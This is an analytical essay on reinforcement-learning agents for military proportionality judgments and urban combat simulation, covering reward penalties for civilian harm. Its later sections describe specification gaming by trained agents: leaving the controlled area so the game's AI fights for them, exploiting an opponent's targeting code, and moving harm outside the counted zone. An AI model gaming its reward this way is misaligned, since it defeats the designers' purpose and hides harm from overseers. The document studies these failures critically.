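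If the 44% accuracy is real, SARSA judged 24 of the 54 states correctly, and the kind of errors it made matters more than the figure itself. Tossing a coin would get 27 right on average. If both studies used the same rule table, 34 of the attacks are proportional and 20 are disproportional, so always answering "proportional" would get 34 right. Maathuis writes that SARSA got a majority of the proportional attacks right, which means at least 18. At most 6 of its correct answers can then come from the disproportional attacks, so it approved at least 14 attacks that are excessive under the expert rule. The reward penalizes both kinds of error equally, subtracting 10 points for approving an excessive attack or rejecting a lawful one.

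### What counts as harm

The expert rule changed when Maathuis added psychological harm. In the Q-learning study, 20 states are disproportional when only physical harm counts and 22 when psychological harm counts too, so at least two combinations of the four grades went from acceptable to excessive. The agent scored 100% under both definitions, so its accuracy is no evidence of which definition, if either, is legally correct. A trainer has to decide that before training, and the agent will reproduce the decision.

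Maathuis's own papers differ on how many states are disproportional under the wider definition. The system dynamics paper has 24 when psychological harm is included, two more than the Q-learning study, and does not explain the difference. Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation* draws starting states at random from a similar table. Its text reports that 46.5% of them were proportional under the wider definition, but its results table gives about 60%. The 60% figure would fit 22 disproportional states, while 46.5% fits neither count. An adviser trained on the version with 22 disproportional states would approve some attacks that one trained on the version with 24 would reject.

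The system dynamics paper also describes higher military advantage as pushing the verdict towards "disproportional", which reverses the legal test. This may only be a slip in the description of a diagram. Anyone with the full rule table could find out in a few minutes by checking whether more harm ever makes an excessive attack acceptable, or more advantage ever makes an acceptable attack excessive.

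### A verdict that goes out of date

Each of the 54 states describes a single moment, but in an operation the facts change while people are still judging them. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a human planner and an AI adviser who assess proportionality together and learn from each other. The simulation is a system dynamics model, in which a few quantities change according to fixed equations, and it does not use reinforcement learning.

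The imagined operation is a cyberattack that disables a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft can get through. Because civilian services share the city's infrastructure, the attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. The model tracks the planner's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the planner's trust in the AI, the planner's workload, and how much authority the AI has. The AI's authority grows with trust and shared understanding and shrinks with uncertainty. At the starting values, trust adds 0.18 to the growth rate of authority, shared understanding adds about 0.09, and uncertainty subtracts about 0.09, so the AI's authority rises at first.

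For the first 30 minutes, the planner and the AI learn from each other, and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses and the AI quickly loses its authority. The modelled military advantage falls below zero while the collateral damage remains high. The score is positive for only 44% of the mission window, a figure that matches SARSA's accuracy by coincidence. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team would have to delay the attack, abandon it or replan it.

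Military advantage falls because Maathuis and Cools make it depend partly on the AI's authority. This is an odd assumption, since disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to the attacker however much the planner trusts the software. The 44% follows from this equation and the chosen starting values, so it is not an estimate of how often such an attack would be lawful. The simulation is more useful for showing how a proportionality judgement can change over time. A favourable verdict from the tenth minute would no longer hold in the fortieth, and an agent that classifies a fixed description once cannot detect the change.

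### The argument over machine judgment

Maathuis's agents learn the kind of pre-defined table that commanders do not have, and much of the case against the agents is that no such table could be adequate. Maathuis reports in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025) that the legal scholar Fenrick stresses how difficult it is to compare military advantage and civilian harm in quantifiable terms. Two attacks with the same four grades can differ in ways a commander would consider decisive, for example if the civilians at risk in one are patients who cannot leave.

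In *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard*, Taylor Woodcock (2024) treats proportionality as a practice of legal reasoning and asks whether software that takes part in it displaces the human agency of commanders and their teams. A commander who accepts a verdict from a rule table instead of reasoning through the attack can only report the software's recommendation afterwards, not explain why the harm seemed acceptable. Rosen, whom Maathuis also cites, asks who is accountable for a decision that an automated system has informed. Keeping a human in charge may not be enough to solve this problem. According to the Asser Institute, Woodcock expects decision-support software to face less scrutiny and far fewer obstacles to deployment than autonomous weapons, although it can influence which targets people select.

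Critics can also point out that military advantage depends on the campaign. A bridge may have great military value the day before enemy forces need to cross it and almost none the day after, although the bridge and the people living beside it are the same. Maathuis accepts this point in the paper on system dynamics, writing that the phase of a campaign and the depletion of resources can profoundly influence the judgment of proportionality, and criticises existing models for treating proportionality as a fixed threshold.

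Armed forces also have less to teach a model about military advantage than about collateral damage. In *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*, Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) drew on interviews with forty experienced commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. They found that forces have an established method for estimating collateral damage but rely on the reasoning of the commander and staff to assess military advantage. One of the experts said that it rests on "the feeling of knowing the opponent". A trainer can't easily convert that feeling into a rating of low, medium or high.

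Maathuis's models avoid this difficulty by taking military advantage as an input. A commander could grade each type of target before a mission, set limits on harm, and revise both as the campaign develops. The machine would then apply human judgment and wouldn't need its own. Armed forces already issue rules of engagement in advance, and Maathuis offers the system dynamics model as a way to inform those rules. Commanders also set the American casualty cut-off values beforehand.

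This is a reasonable answer as long as the grades are current and the attack resembles those the commander had in mind. If communications fail, the agent may keep using yesterday's value for the bridge. A designer could reduce that risk by giving each grade an expiry time, after which the agent must treat the advantage as low or ask again. An attack that nobody foresaw is harder to deal with because the commander has never judged anything like it, and the rule table will still return an answer with no sign that the case is different.

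Defenders also argue that human judgment is a poor standard for machines. Maathuis believes that AI could make these decisions more transparent and consistent, and less subjective. The 2020 study gives some support to this criticism of human judgment. The military experts whom Maathuis and colleagues consulted said that a proportionality judgment can vary with a commander's background, culture, stress, appetite for risk and even religion. Legal advisers also differ, with some reading "excessive" as a "shock to the conscience" and others as a "significant imbalance". An attack can be clearly unbalanced without shocking anyone, so its approval may depend on which reading the adviser uses.

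A trained agent would remove this variation, but it would not necessarily be right more often. If the expert behind the rule accepts too many deaths, the agent will repeat that error in every similar attack. When officers disagree, they can at least see that a case is difficult. Maathuis's expert rule assigns one correct answer to each state, so it removes the disagreement found in the interviews. Neither reinforcement learning study compares its agent with human officers on the same attacks, so the claim of better judgment is untested.

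A trainer could record disagreement among military lawyers by asking, say, twenty of them to judge each attack separately. If nineteen call an attack excessive, the software can fairly safely warn the commander. If they split eleven to nine, a single verdict would hide the disagreement, so the software should show the split and leave the decision to the commander.

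## Building a simulated city with civilians in it

Maathuis's agents are given a ready-made rating of the civilian harm an attack causes. But an agent that moves and fights in a city has to learn which of its own actions cause harm, and it can do so only in a simulator that contains people, tracks where they are and records what happens to them. The combat simulators that researchers have described publicly are mostly used to test whether an agent can win, and they contain mainly what that test needs.

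### What published combat simulators reward

In Atlatl, each unit starts with 100 strength points. According to Black and Darken, every point of damage to the enemy adds one to the score, and every point to the agent's own units subtracts one. Holding the only city on a map is worth 24 points per phase, and each turn has two phases. Even if the two sides fought over the city for the whole game, the only losses counted in the score would be their own.

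Other projects use similar rewards. *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2022) rewards the commander in its battalion-level simulator, ReLeGSim, for the outcome of the battle. In a later version, an operator can tell the commander to prioritise speed or keeping its own losses low. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) simulates fighter aircraft that engage each other beyond visual range. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how US Army researchers adapted the commercial game StarCraft II and the military planning simulator OpSim to a fictional brigade attack. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) trained a squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a mock village at an Army training centre in California.

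| Simulator | Adds to the score | Subtracts from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Atlatl | damage to the enemy, cities held | damage to own units, cities the enemy holds |
| ReLeGSim | winning, or meeting the operator's priority | own losses, if the operator gives them priority |
| BVR Sim | good position, missile hits, evasion, survival, victory | repeated missile launches, defeat |
| StarCraft II (Army version) | crossing a dry riverbed, destroying enemy units | retreating across it, losing units |
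| OpSim | damaging or destroying enemy units | damage to own units, distance from the goal |
| AGAMOTTO | killing enemy soldiers, moving closer to them | losing soldiers, moving away, hitting obstacles |

None of the six published descriptions includes civilians in the scenario or a reward term for harming them. The omission is easy to overlook in BVR Sim because the fighting takes place in the air, but civilian airliners also use that airspace.

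The Army's 2021 results suggest that an agent can learn to protect whatever the reward counts. In OpSim, a commander that followed expert rules lost about 4 units per battle, while the trained agent lost about 0.4. It had learned to fight only with its armour and infantry companies, which had its most lethal vehicles, and to keep more vulnerable units away from the enemy. Civilians would be harder to protect, since the agent can't order them to stay back and often can't see them.

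Corbett's experiment shows why a simulator should record harm separately from the score. In the first set-up, the agent averaged 7.75 points per episode without killing any enemy soldiers or losing any of its own. The points probably came from a small bonus for moving closer to the enemy, the only positive term in the reward table that doesn't require a kill. Corbett attributes the result to the agent converging early on a mediocre policy. Anyone who looked only at the reward curve would have thought the training had worked. In a simulator with civilians, the score could likewise rise while the agent harmed more of them.

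### Where people are, and what they do under fire

Simulated civilians first need a daily routine. *Towards Universal Urban Patterns-of-Life Simulation* (Reia, de Arruda and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of American cities that can handle more than 20 million residents. Workers go to work and students go to school. Everyone also has needs for food, company and errands, which grow over time. When a need passes a threshold, the resident makes a trip to meet it, usually to a place high on their own list of favourites. The day's pattern emerges from these rules rather than from a fixed timetable.

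Reia and colleagues compared the results with a 2017 national travel survey on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the same settings for every city, most cities scored above 0.80, but the number of trips per day in Austin scored only 0.66. An agent trained among such residents could learn that a street is crowded at noon and almost empty before dawn, and that waiting a few hours can avoid harm.

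But the survey covers peacetime. In a besieged city the schools may be closed, and people may queue for water in the morning and sleep in cellars. In the model, longer commutes left simulated residents of San Jose less time for errands and recreation. A closed bridge could therefore change where people are all day, including people who never meant to cross it.

Second, the simulated civilians must react to danger. *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025) lists six ways civilians behave when a gunman attacks: they run with the crowd, run by a route of their own, run and then hide, hide where they are, freeze, or fight back. Someone who runs with the crowd turns up in the next street, while someone who hides is still in the building but out of sight. If every simulated civilian ran away, the agent would learn to treat a street with nobody in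 sight as empty.

The list of reactions comes from shootings that are usually over within minutes. After weeks of shelling, more people may ignore a distant explosion, and some can't run because they are caring for a patient or a child. Without good data on how common each reaction is, a designer should vary the proportions from one episode to the next.

### How an omission becomes a lesson

Suppose an alarm has emptied a street and an agent arrives an hour later. Fighting through the street earns 10 points. If residents are at home, this injures two of them on average, and a penalty of 3 points each reduces the total to 4. A detour earns 8 points. The agent can also use one move to check the street first, but a discount factor of 0.9 then reduces whatever it earns next by a tenth.

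In one simulator, civilians who flee never come back, so the street is always empty. Going straight in earns 10 points and checking for civilians first earns 9, so after enough episodes the agent stops checking.

In another simulator, there is a 40% chance that the residents have returned within the hour. Going straight in earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 points on average. Checking first and taking the detour if anyone is home earns 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8), or about 8.3, so the agent learns to check.

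Both simulators use the same rewards and penalties. Yet in a city where people do return, the policy trained in the first simulator would injure an average of 0.8 people per street. Testing it in that simulator would not reveal the problem, because the harm recorded there is always zero.

Goecks and colleagues found a cruder example in their early experiments. A flaw in the simulator let armoured vehicles cross terrain that was supposed to be impassable, and the agent learned to use it. They warn that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone examines the trained policy closely. A vehicle driving through an empty street would be harder to spot in a replay than a tank crossing impassable ground, because it looks normal unless the reviewer asks why the street is empty.

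### What the agent can see

The simulator has to keep the true state of the city separate from what the agent observes. It needs the true state to count casualties correctly, but a policy that receives that state will learn to depend on information it won't have in the field.

ReLeGSim already separates the enemy's true situation from what its agents can observe. The agents work under a "fog of war" and have to send out units to find the enemy. During training, a second network that predicts future reward receives the enemy's true situation. This helps the policy learn, and the agent doesn't need that network afterwards. A designer could treat civilians the same way by counting harm to everyone in a building while showing the policy only the people its sensors could detect.

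In Corbett's set-up, the agent observes only its own coordinates and those of its objective. Adding residents to the village and a penalty for shooting them would help very little, because the agent could not tell an occupied street from an empty one. At best it could learn to avoid places where people had often been in earlier episodes.

Fog of war in these simulators hides enemy units until they come into view, but every visible unit is clearly identified as belonging to one side or the other. A simulated city also needs fighters without uniforms, civilians carrying objects that look like weapons, and a perception system that sometimes mistakes one group for the other.

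The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the system mistakes a man with a ladder for a man with a launcher 10% of the time. If the simulator draws a new random error at every look, three looks in a row will all be wrong only once in a thousand times, and the agent learns to trust three quick looks. In the field, the same ladder in the same bad light will tend to produce the same mistake, so the error rate after three looks may still be close to 10%. A simulator that ties errors to causes such as darkness or viewing angle would teach the agent to change position or wait for daylight.

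### Damage to buildings and services

The soldiers in Corbett's village can't enter buildings or take cover in them. The buildings have realistic shapes but serve only as obstacles. To learn restraint, an agent needs buildings that contain people and can be damaged.

The simulation also needs to link buildings to the services they use, so that the loss of a substation can leave a clinic without power once its generator runs out of fuel. The designer can attribute this delayed harm to the right action by comparing the run with one in which the substation survived.

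In the late 2000s, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA linked models of political, economic and social effects to help leaders plan campaigns, according to *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021). That programme supported human planners, who need far fewer simulation runs than a learning agent does.

The extra computing needed to simulate a week of city life after each battle may be manageable. *The Patterns of Life Human Mobility Simulation* (2024) describes a simulator that covers about ten days in the lives of 1,000 residents in one minute, so a week would take about 42 seconds. The Army's StarCraft set-up ran 12,800 battles a day on 35 processors. Adding a simulated week after each one would lengthen each day of training by roughly four hours on the same number of processors. The estimate is rough because the two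 projects used different machines, and simulating how residents cope with power cuts would take longer than simulating their trips to restaurants.

### Fast and crude, or slow and detailed

Simulators for reinforcement learning have to be fast. The StarCraft agents needed more than 40 million steps, or about five days of training, which Goecks and colleagues considered too slow. They had looked for a simulator that was fast, realistic and easy to connect to a learning algorithm, found none that met all their requirements, and adapted a game instead. *Adaptive Synthetic Characters for Military Training* (2021) concluded that most existing military simulation environments were inadequate for reinforcement learning.

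Newer simulators still run slower when they model more detail. ReLeGSim divides the map into squares and runs more than 600 times faster than real time. Corbett's simulator has three-dimensional buildings and individual soldiers and runs at 50 times real time. Adding participants also slows a simulator. The faster version of BVR Sim runs at 104 times real time with one aircraft on each side but only about 22 times with ten. Civilians could have the same effect, because a district has a thousand pedestrians, even though each needs less computation than a jet.

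One compromise is to train in stages. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) describes agents that learned in a simple simulator, moved to a slower and more realistic one, and then went into a real vehicle. In the simple simulator, 1,000 episodes of tabular Q-learning took only one or two minutes. For an urban agent, the simple simulator could teach routes and timing, and the realistic one could add stairwells, smoke and partly hidden people. Both should include civilians, because an agent that first spends millions of steps in an empty city will form habits that the shorter second stage may not correct.

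A more detailed simulation is not always more useful. An agent can't learn restraint in Corbett's village because it has accurate terrain but no residents. A flat grid with a rough count of people in each square would be a better place to start.

### Many cities instead of one

An agent trained in a single city can memorise it. If the market on the fourth street is always empty at 3 p.m., the policy can learn to drive down that street at that time without learning anything about markets in general. Such a policy could be dangerous in a new city even though it would appear careful in the one where it was trained.

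The usual remedy is to randomise the scenario. ReLeGSim generates random maps and forces, and it can also build maps of real places from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. Goecks and colleagues recommend varying the terrain, equipment and location, but they say that how much variety is needed is an open question. A designer simulating civilians would also vary their daily schedules, their reactions to gunfire, the share of residents who have fled and the errors the perception system makes.

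The parts needed for this already exist separately. Reia and colleagues also take their buildings from OpenStreetMap and combine them with census data to create the residents. One set of behavioural rules worked reasonably well in several American cities, so a designer could populate many maps without adjusting the rules for each. Census data would be unreliable in a war zone, where half the population may have left since the last count, so it would be safer to draw the number of residents from a wide range.

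Randomisation only varies what the designer has thought of. If residents never return after an alarm in any of a thousand simulated cities, the agent will learn that streets stay empty once people have left.

### An opponent who learns from restraint

Black and Darken trained their agents against an opponent with fixed rules. The opponent attacked any enemy next to it and otherwise moved according to a score based on nearby enemies and cities. Its rules did not change as the agents learned over ten million steps. The Army's StarCraft agents also faced a scripted or built-in opponent.

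Against such an opponent, restraint seems to lower the agent's score only a little. Suppose that an agent never fires when civilians are near the target, and that each successful attack is worth 10 points. If a scripted opponent happens to be near civilians 20% of the time, the agent can attack in the other 80% of cases and earns 8 points on average, 2 fewer than it would without the rule.

If the opponent also learns, its policy shifts towards staying near civilians, because it survives whenever it is near them and often loses when it isn't. Nobody has to program this tactic. Eventually the opponent is almost always among civilians, and the agent earns close to zero reward. The civilians are also in more danger, because the fighting has moved to where they live.

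If the agent continues to train and is free to drop its rule, whether it keeps the rule depends on what else the simulator lets it do. Firing at the opponent among civilians might injure two people on average, at 3 points each, so it earns 10 − 6 = 4 points. If the only alternative is to hold fire and earn no points, the agent learns to fire. But real fighters have to fetch supplies, change positions and sleep. If the opponent must leave the civilians within five moves, waiting earns 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 points, and the agent learns to wait. A simulated opponent with no such needs could stay beside civilians forever, and the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

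If every opponent hid among civilians, crowds would be a reliable sign of fighters, and an agent that has trouble telling people apart could learn to treat any crowd as suspicious. A mixture is safer, with some opponents who exploit the agent's restraint, some who avoid civilians and some who ignore them.

The designer also has to decide what to reward the opponent for. GCSP's *Addressing the use of human shield* points out that civilian casualties can undermine support for the attacker even when the attack is lawful. An opponent rewarded for that loss of support would learn to provoke attacks as well as to avoid them. Some simulators, including BVR Sim and OpSim, already let both sides learn, but they have no civilians, so neither side can exploit the other's efforts to spare them.

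### Human shields in the harm count

An attacker still has duties towards civilians whom the enemy uses as shields, but attacking a shielded target can be lawful if the expected advantage justifies the harm, as GCSP notes. A trainer who teaches the AI never to fire on a shielded target is therefore choosing a stricter rule than the law requires.

Lawyers disagree about how to count human shields. *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* argues that civilians forced to act as shields keep their full protection, while volunteers count as taking a direct part in hostilities and lose their immunity from attack while they act as shields. *A Chink in the Armor*, a law review article, identifies two competing views on how to account for shields when judging proportionality. One question in the wider dispute is whether an attacker may give less weight to harm to involuntary shields.

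A trainer has to answer this question, because the simulator needs a number for how much each shield counts. In the example above, if shields count in full, firing earns 4 points and waiting earns 5.9, so the agent waits. If each shield counts for half, the penalty falls from 6 points to 3, firing earns 7, and the agent fires. If the simulator labels everyone near a fighter as a shield, the discount would also apply to residents who just live next door.

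The agent would have difficulty telling forced human shields from voluntary ones. A camera can show a person standing on a bridge but seldom whether that person chose to be there. If the simulator gave the agent a label for volunteers, the agent would learn to rely on information that its sensors can't supply.

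## Penalising civilian harm in the reward

Once a simulator counts civilian harm, the trainer has to decide how much that harm costs the agent. The simplest method is to subtract it from the score. If V is the mission value of what the agent achieves and H is the number of civilian casualties it causes, the reward is

R = V − λH

The weight λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the number of points the agent loses per casualty.

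### One number, three behaviours

Suppose fighters hold a house on a street where some residents are still at home. The house is a lawful target. The agent can act now, wait until more residents have left, or hold fire altogether. Waiting has a lower mission value than acting now because the fighters may escape.

| | Mission value | Expected harm | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 20 | Score at λ = 150 |
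|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 8 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 2 | −37 |
| Wait | 5.4 | 0.05 | 5.15 | 4.4 | −2.1 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting now gains 2.6 more points of mission value than waiting and causes 0.25 more expected casualties. The two options tie when 0.25λ = 2.6, or λ = 10.4. Waiting ties with holding fire when 0.05λ = 5.4, or λ = 108. So in the same situation, the agent acts now if λ is below 10.4, waits if it is between 10.4 and 108, and holds fire if it is above 108.

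λ is therefore an exchange rate between military gain and civilian lives, whether or not its designers describe it that way. At λ = 20, the agent will accept one more expected casualty for any gain above 20 points. A designer who leaves civilians out of the reward has set the rate at zero.

Military simulators already contain exchange rates like this for soldiers. In the Army's OpSim experiments, destroying an enemy unit added 1 point and losing a friendly one subtracted 1 point. Goecks and colleagues observe that trained policies will sacrifice their own units if this raises the final score, which a human commander might not accept. They penalised losses to discourage this, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals.

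The exchange rate can also change even if λ stays the same. If a programmer doubles every mission value, the two thresholds double to 20.8 and 216, and an agent trained at λ = 15 will act now instead of waiting. A simulator that misses half the casualties has the same effect. An outsider who learns only that a developer "used a λ of 15" can't tell how careful the agent is.

### Choosing the exchange rate

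A trainer could estimate λ from what officers say they would do. If they would wait in the street example, λ must lie between 10.4 and 108. The trainer could then describe a second case, in which waiting gives up 3 points of mission value and avoids 0.1 expected casualties. If the officers would act at once there, λ must be below 30. More cases would narrow the range further, but if the answers conflict, no single λ fits them all and the trainer would have to overrule some of them.

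Checking only the street example would not be enough, because values of 20 and 60 both make the agent wait there. In the second case, an agent trained at 20 acts at once, while one trained at 60 waits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The method infers which objectives fit that evidence and plans cautiously where those objectives give different rewards. An agent unsure whether λ should be 20 or 60 would lean towards waiting in the second case. The method relies on approximations, and its caution covers only the objectives it considers possible.

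A designer could also make the rate λ an input that the commander sets before each mission, as Möbius and colleagues did with the operator's priority. That would give the choice to someone responsible for the operation, but it would require training and testing the agent over the whole range of values. A commander under pressure could also lower λ to 5.

### Reward values in PyReason

*Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (Mukherji, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes PyReason, a logic-based program that can serve as a fast simulator. The researchers used it to train agents in a war game on a 64-square grid, where each team tries to reach the other's base or shoot all its opponents.

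| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shooting an opponent | +400 |
| Winning | +250 |
| Valid action | −2 |
| Invalid action, such as firing without ammunition | −10 |
| Unsafe or illegal action | −200 |
| Being shot | −200 |
| Losing | −250 |

"Unsafe" here means actions such as trying to move through mountains or off the map, and the game has no civilians. The penalty for an unsafe action equals the penalty for a hundred valid ones, so the reward favours taking a detour to avoid it. But the difference between losing and winning is 500 points. If a designer reused these values and deducted 200 points per civilian casualty, an agent that turned a defeat into a victory by harming two civilians would still score 100 points more than if it had lost.

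Mukherji and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not guarantee that the agent will avoid unsafe actions, so they also made the simulator block those actions.

### Harm that is rare in the data

An expected harm of 0.3 could mean a 3% chance of ten casualties. At λ = 20, acting now would then earn 8 points in 97% of episodes and lose 192 points in the other 3%. The average is 2 points, less than the 4.4 for waiting. But if the algorithm updates the policy after every 20 attempts at acting now, each batch has a 54% chance of containing no casualties. In such a batch, acting now looks better than waiting, so the update makes the policy more likely to act now.

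Larger batches help unless the harm is too rare to appear in most of them. If it occurs once in 10,000 episodes, about 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no examples of it. PPO's clipping can make the problem worse, because a batch that includes the harm may lower the probability of acting immediately by only about as much as a harm-free batch raised it. Making the penalty ten times larger would then have little effect.

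The usual remedy is to penalise expected harm instead of actual casualties. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, applied the same idea to missile hits. Two simulated aircraft were learning to fight a third, and sometimes a bad shot was rewarded or a good one punished by chance. To avoid the computation needed for many reruns, Toubman and colleagues rewarded the probability of a hit. Their agents performed significantly better than agents rewarded only for winning, and better than agents with a hand-weighted reward for victory, speed and saving missiles.

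This remedy depends on knowing the probability. In Toubman and colleagues' simulator, the same formula set the reward and determined whether a missile would have hit, so the reward was exact. A trainer has no such formula for the residents of a real street. If the estimate used in training is too low for a certain kind of building, the agent will learn to treat those buildings as safe.

A trainer can also stage dangerous situations more often. If the ten people are in the line of fire in 30% of training episodes instead of 3%, the agent encounters this danger ten times as often. The algorithm then gives those episodes less weight so that the average stays correct. But this works only for dangers the designer knows about, and an error in the weights would make the agent too cautious or too reckless.

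### Harm that comes after the episode

In the street example, leaving out delayed harm raises the λ at which the agent starts to wait. If 0.2 of the 0.3 expected casualties from acting now occur the next morning, because a damaged power line has left a clinic without electricity, an episode that ends at noon misses them. The agent then loses only 0.1λ for acting now and starts to wait at λ = 52 instead of 10.4. An agent trained at λ = 20 therefore acts now, although it would have waited if the penalty had included all the harm.

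The penalty can include harm that occurs in the days after the mission if the designer simulates those days and stops discounting the harm. The longer simulation requires more computing and makes the reward signal noisier. Over a week in a city at war, many people come to harm for reasons unrelated to the agent, so the algorithm needs more episodes to isolate the effect of one decision.

Penalising the agent when it acts, based on a forecast of the later harm, gives a much clearer signal. For example, the designer could train a separate model on long simulations to predict how many patients a power cut would endanger. The agent then learns quickly, but it also learns the model's mistakes.

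The policy also needs observations that connect earlier actions to later effects. Mukherji and colleagues tested a simple version of this by slowing one of the two agents on each team, so that each of its moves took two time steps. Policies given only the current situation won at most 59% of their games, while policies also given the previous step won up to 85%. The latter needed more training because their observations were twice as large. One extra step was enough for a two-step delay, but if a clinic's generator lasts twenty hours, the policy would need a much longer memory or an observation of the remaining fuel.

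### Harm caused by several agents

Several agents can contribute to the same harm. One vehicle might block a street, which sends residents down an alley where a second vehicle is firing. If the trainer penalises the whole team for every casualty, a vehicle on the other side of the district receives the same penalty as the one that fired. With ten vehicles, most of each one's penalty is unrelated to its own actions, which slows learning. If the trainer penalises only the vehicle that fired, the one that blocked the street never learns to leave an escape route open.

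The standard solution is to penalise each agent for the harm it added. The simulator reruns the episode with one agent's action replaced by doing nothing, and the penalty is the additional harm in the original run. This requires one more run per agent. It also fails if two vehicles fire on the same house and either shot alone would have caused all the harm. Removing one shot changes nothing, so neither vehicle is penalised. Averaging each agent's added harm over every possible combination of agents fixes this, but ten agents have 1,024 combinations to simulate.

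The air combat study divided credit using a rule that needed less computation. The first missile to arrive was credited with its full hit probability, and later ones with a share of the remaining probability. Applied to harm, if two shots each had a 50% chance of injuring the same resident, the rule would penalise the first vehicle 0.5λ and the second 0.25λ. The total is correct, because there is a 75% chance that at least one shot injures the resident. But each vehicle could halve its own penalty by letting the other fire first.

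### Agents that learn to do nothing

An untrained agent acts at random, so in a simulated city it harms many people and rarely achieves anything. Suppose it completes the mission in one attempt out of a hundred and causes an average of 0.3 casualties per attempt. Its average score is then 0.08 − 0.3λ, which is negative for any λ above about 0.27. Holding fire scores zero, so the agent soon learns to do that instead. It then gets no more practice at the mission and may never discover that a skilled attempt would score 6.5 at λ = 5.

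Mukherji and colleagues saw this kind of caution when they penalised the agent's own losses. With a 400-point penalty for being shot, the agent learned to hide behind mountains instead of trying to win. Halving the penalty produced a more balanced policy. They also had to keep the penalty for firing without ammunition low, because higher values led the agent to avoid shooting altogether.

But an agent can be inactive even when the penalty isn't too high. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) trained a team of eight simulated soldiers in StarCraft II. The team earned 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and lost nothing for casualties. Even so, three of the ten models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to do nothing. They let the clock run out and won at most 20% of their battles. Basak and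 colleagues suggest that agents often fail to explore enough.

Those three models also appeared best at avoiding casualties, because their soldiers hardly ever fought. A trainer who compares agents by civilian harm should therefore always report mission success as well.

One common remedy for inaction is to start with a low λ and raise it as the agent improves. The agent learns the task before the full penalty applies, but it also learns to ignore civilians and has to unlearn this later. By then it usually explores less, so some of these habits may persist. Another remedy is to give the agent expert knowledge at the start. When Basak and colleagues placed the team in two separate groups, as Army doctrine for the manoeuvre recommends, the average win rate rose from 70% to 91%. Each average came from ten models that differed widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Expert guidance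 can also keep the agent from finding options that the experts did not consider, including safer ones.

Inaction can also cause harm. In the street example, holding fire has an expected harm of zero, but the fighters might shell the next district if the agent leaves them alone. If the designer counted 0.1 expected casualties from that shelling, waiting would be better than holding fire at every value of λ, because it would cause less harm and achieve more. A high penalty leads to inaction in the example only because the designer assumed that inaction harms nobody.

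### Specification gaming in combat simulators

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning the reward as written while defeating its purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) traces it to two causes: flaws or simplifications in the simulator, and a written reward that differs from what the designer intended. It warns that agents may "farm" intermediate rewards or end an episode early to collect the final reward.

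*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test environment published in 2019. Researchers wanted agents to learn to command units in battle, but the agents learned to leave the area where they had control. The game's own fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them. This maximised their reward and was easier than learning to fight.

Basak and colleagues trained their team in a modified version of the same environment and found that one model exploited its opponent's software. The built-in opponent chased soldiers in the order they had set off sensors on the map. The best of the ten models trained without doctrine learned to place its soldiers in roughly the reverse order, so the opponent pursued soldiers who had moved to the rear while the others fired on it. This is closer to clever tactics than to cheating, but it would stop working against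 an enemy that chose its targets differently.

A flawed reward can produce worse behaviour in more capable agents. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards, and the more capable agents often scored higher on the written reward but lower on the true goal. In one traffic simulation, small models let a car merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped it, which raised the written reward and worsened the traffic flow that the reward was supposed to measure. The change came suddenly as the models grew, so a designer who had tested only small models would have had little warning.

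The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem as a daily issue in practice and reports that most practical reward functions are open to it to some degree. The book also recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the reward. For a combat agent, those measures would include casualties that the reward doesn't count.

### Moving harm out of the count

An agent penalised for civilian harm can reduce the penalty by causing less harm or by causing harm that the simulator doesn't count. Suppose the simulator counts casualties only inside one district. The agent could act now from a position near the boundary and still cause 0.3 expected casualties, but 0.25 of them would fall outside the district. Its score would then be 8 − 0.05λ, which is higher than the score for waiting at every value of λ.

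Raising the penalty per casualty, λ, gives the agent more incentive to move harm to where it isn't counted. Moving 0.25 casualties out of the count lowers the total penalty by 5 points at λ = 20 and by 25 points at λ = 100. If recorded harm falls after a trainer increases λ, the trainer can't tell from that figure alone whether the agent has become more careful or has moved the harm elsewhere. A second count over the whole city would show which happened.

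Agents can also exploit the end of an episode by capturing the objective before delayed harm occurs. Training can produce this behaviour even if the agent has no information about that harm, because fast attacks score better than slow ones, partly by leaving less time for casualties to appear.

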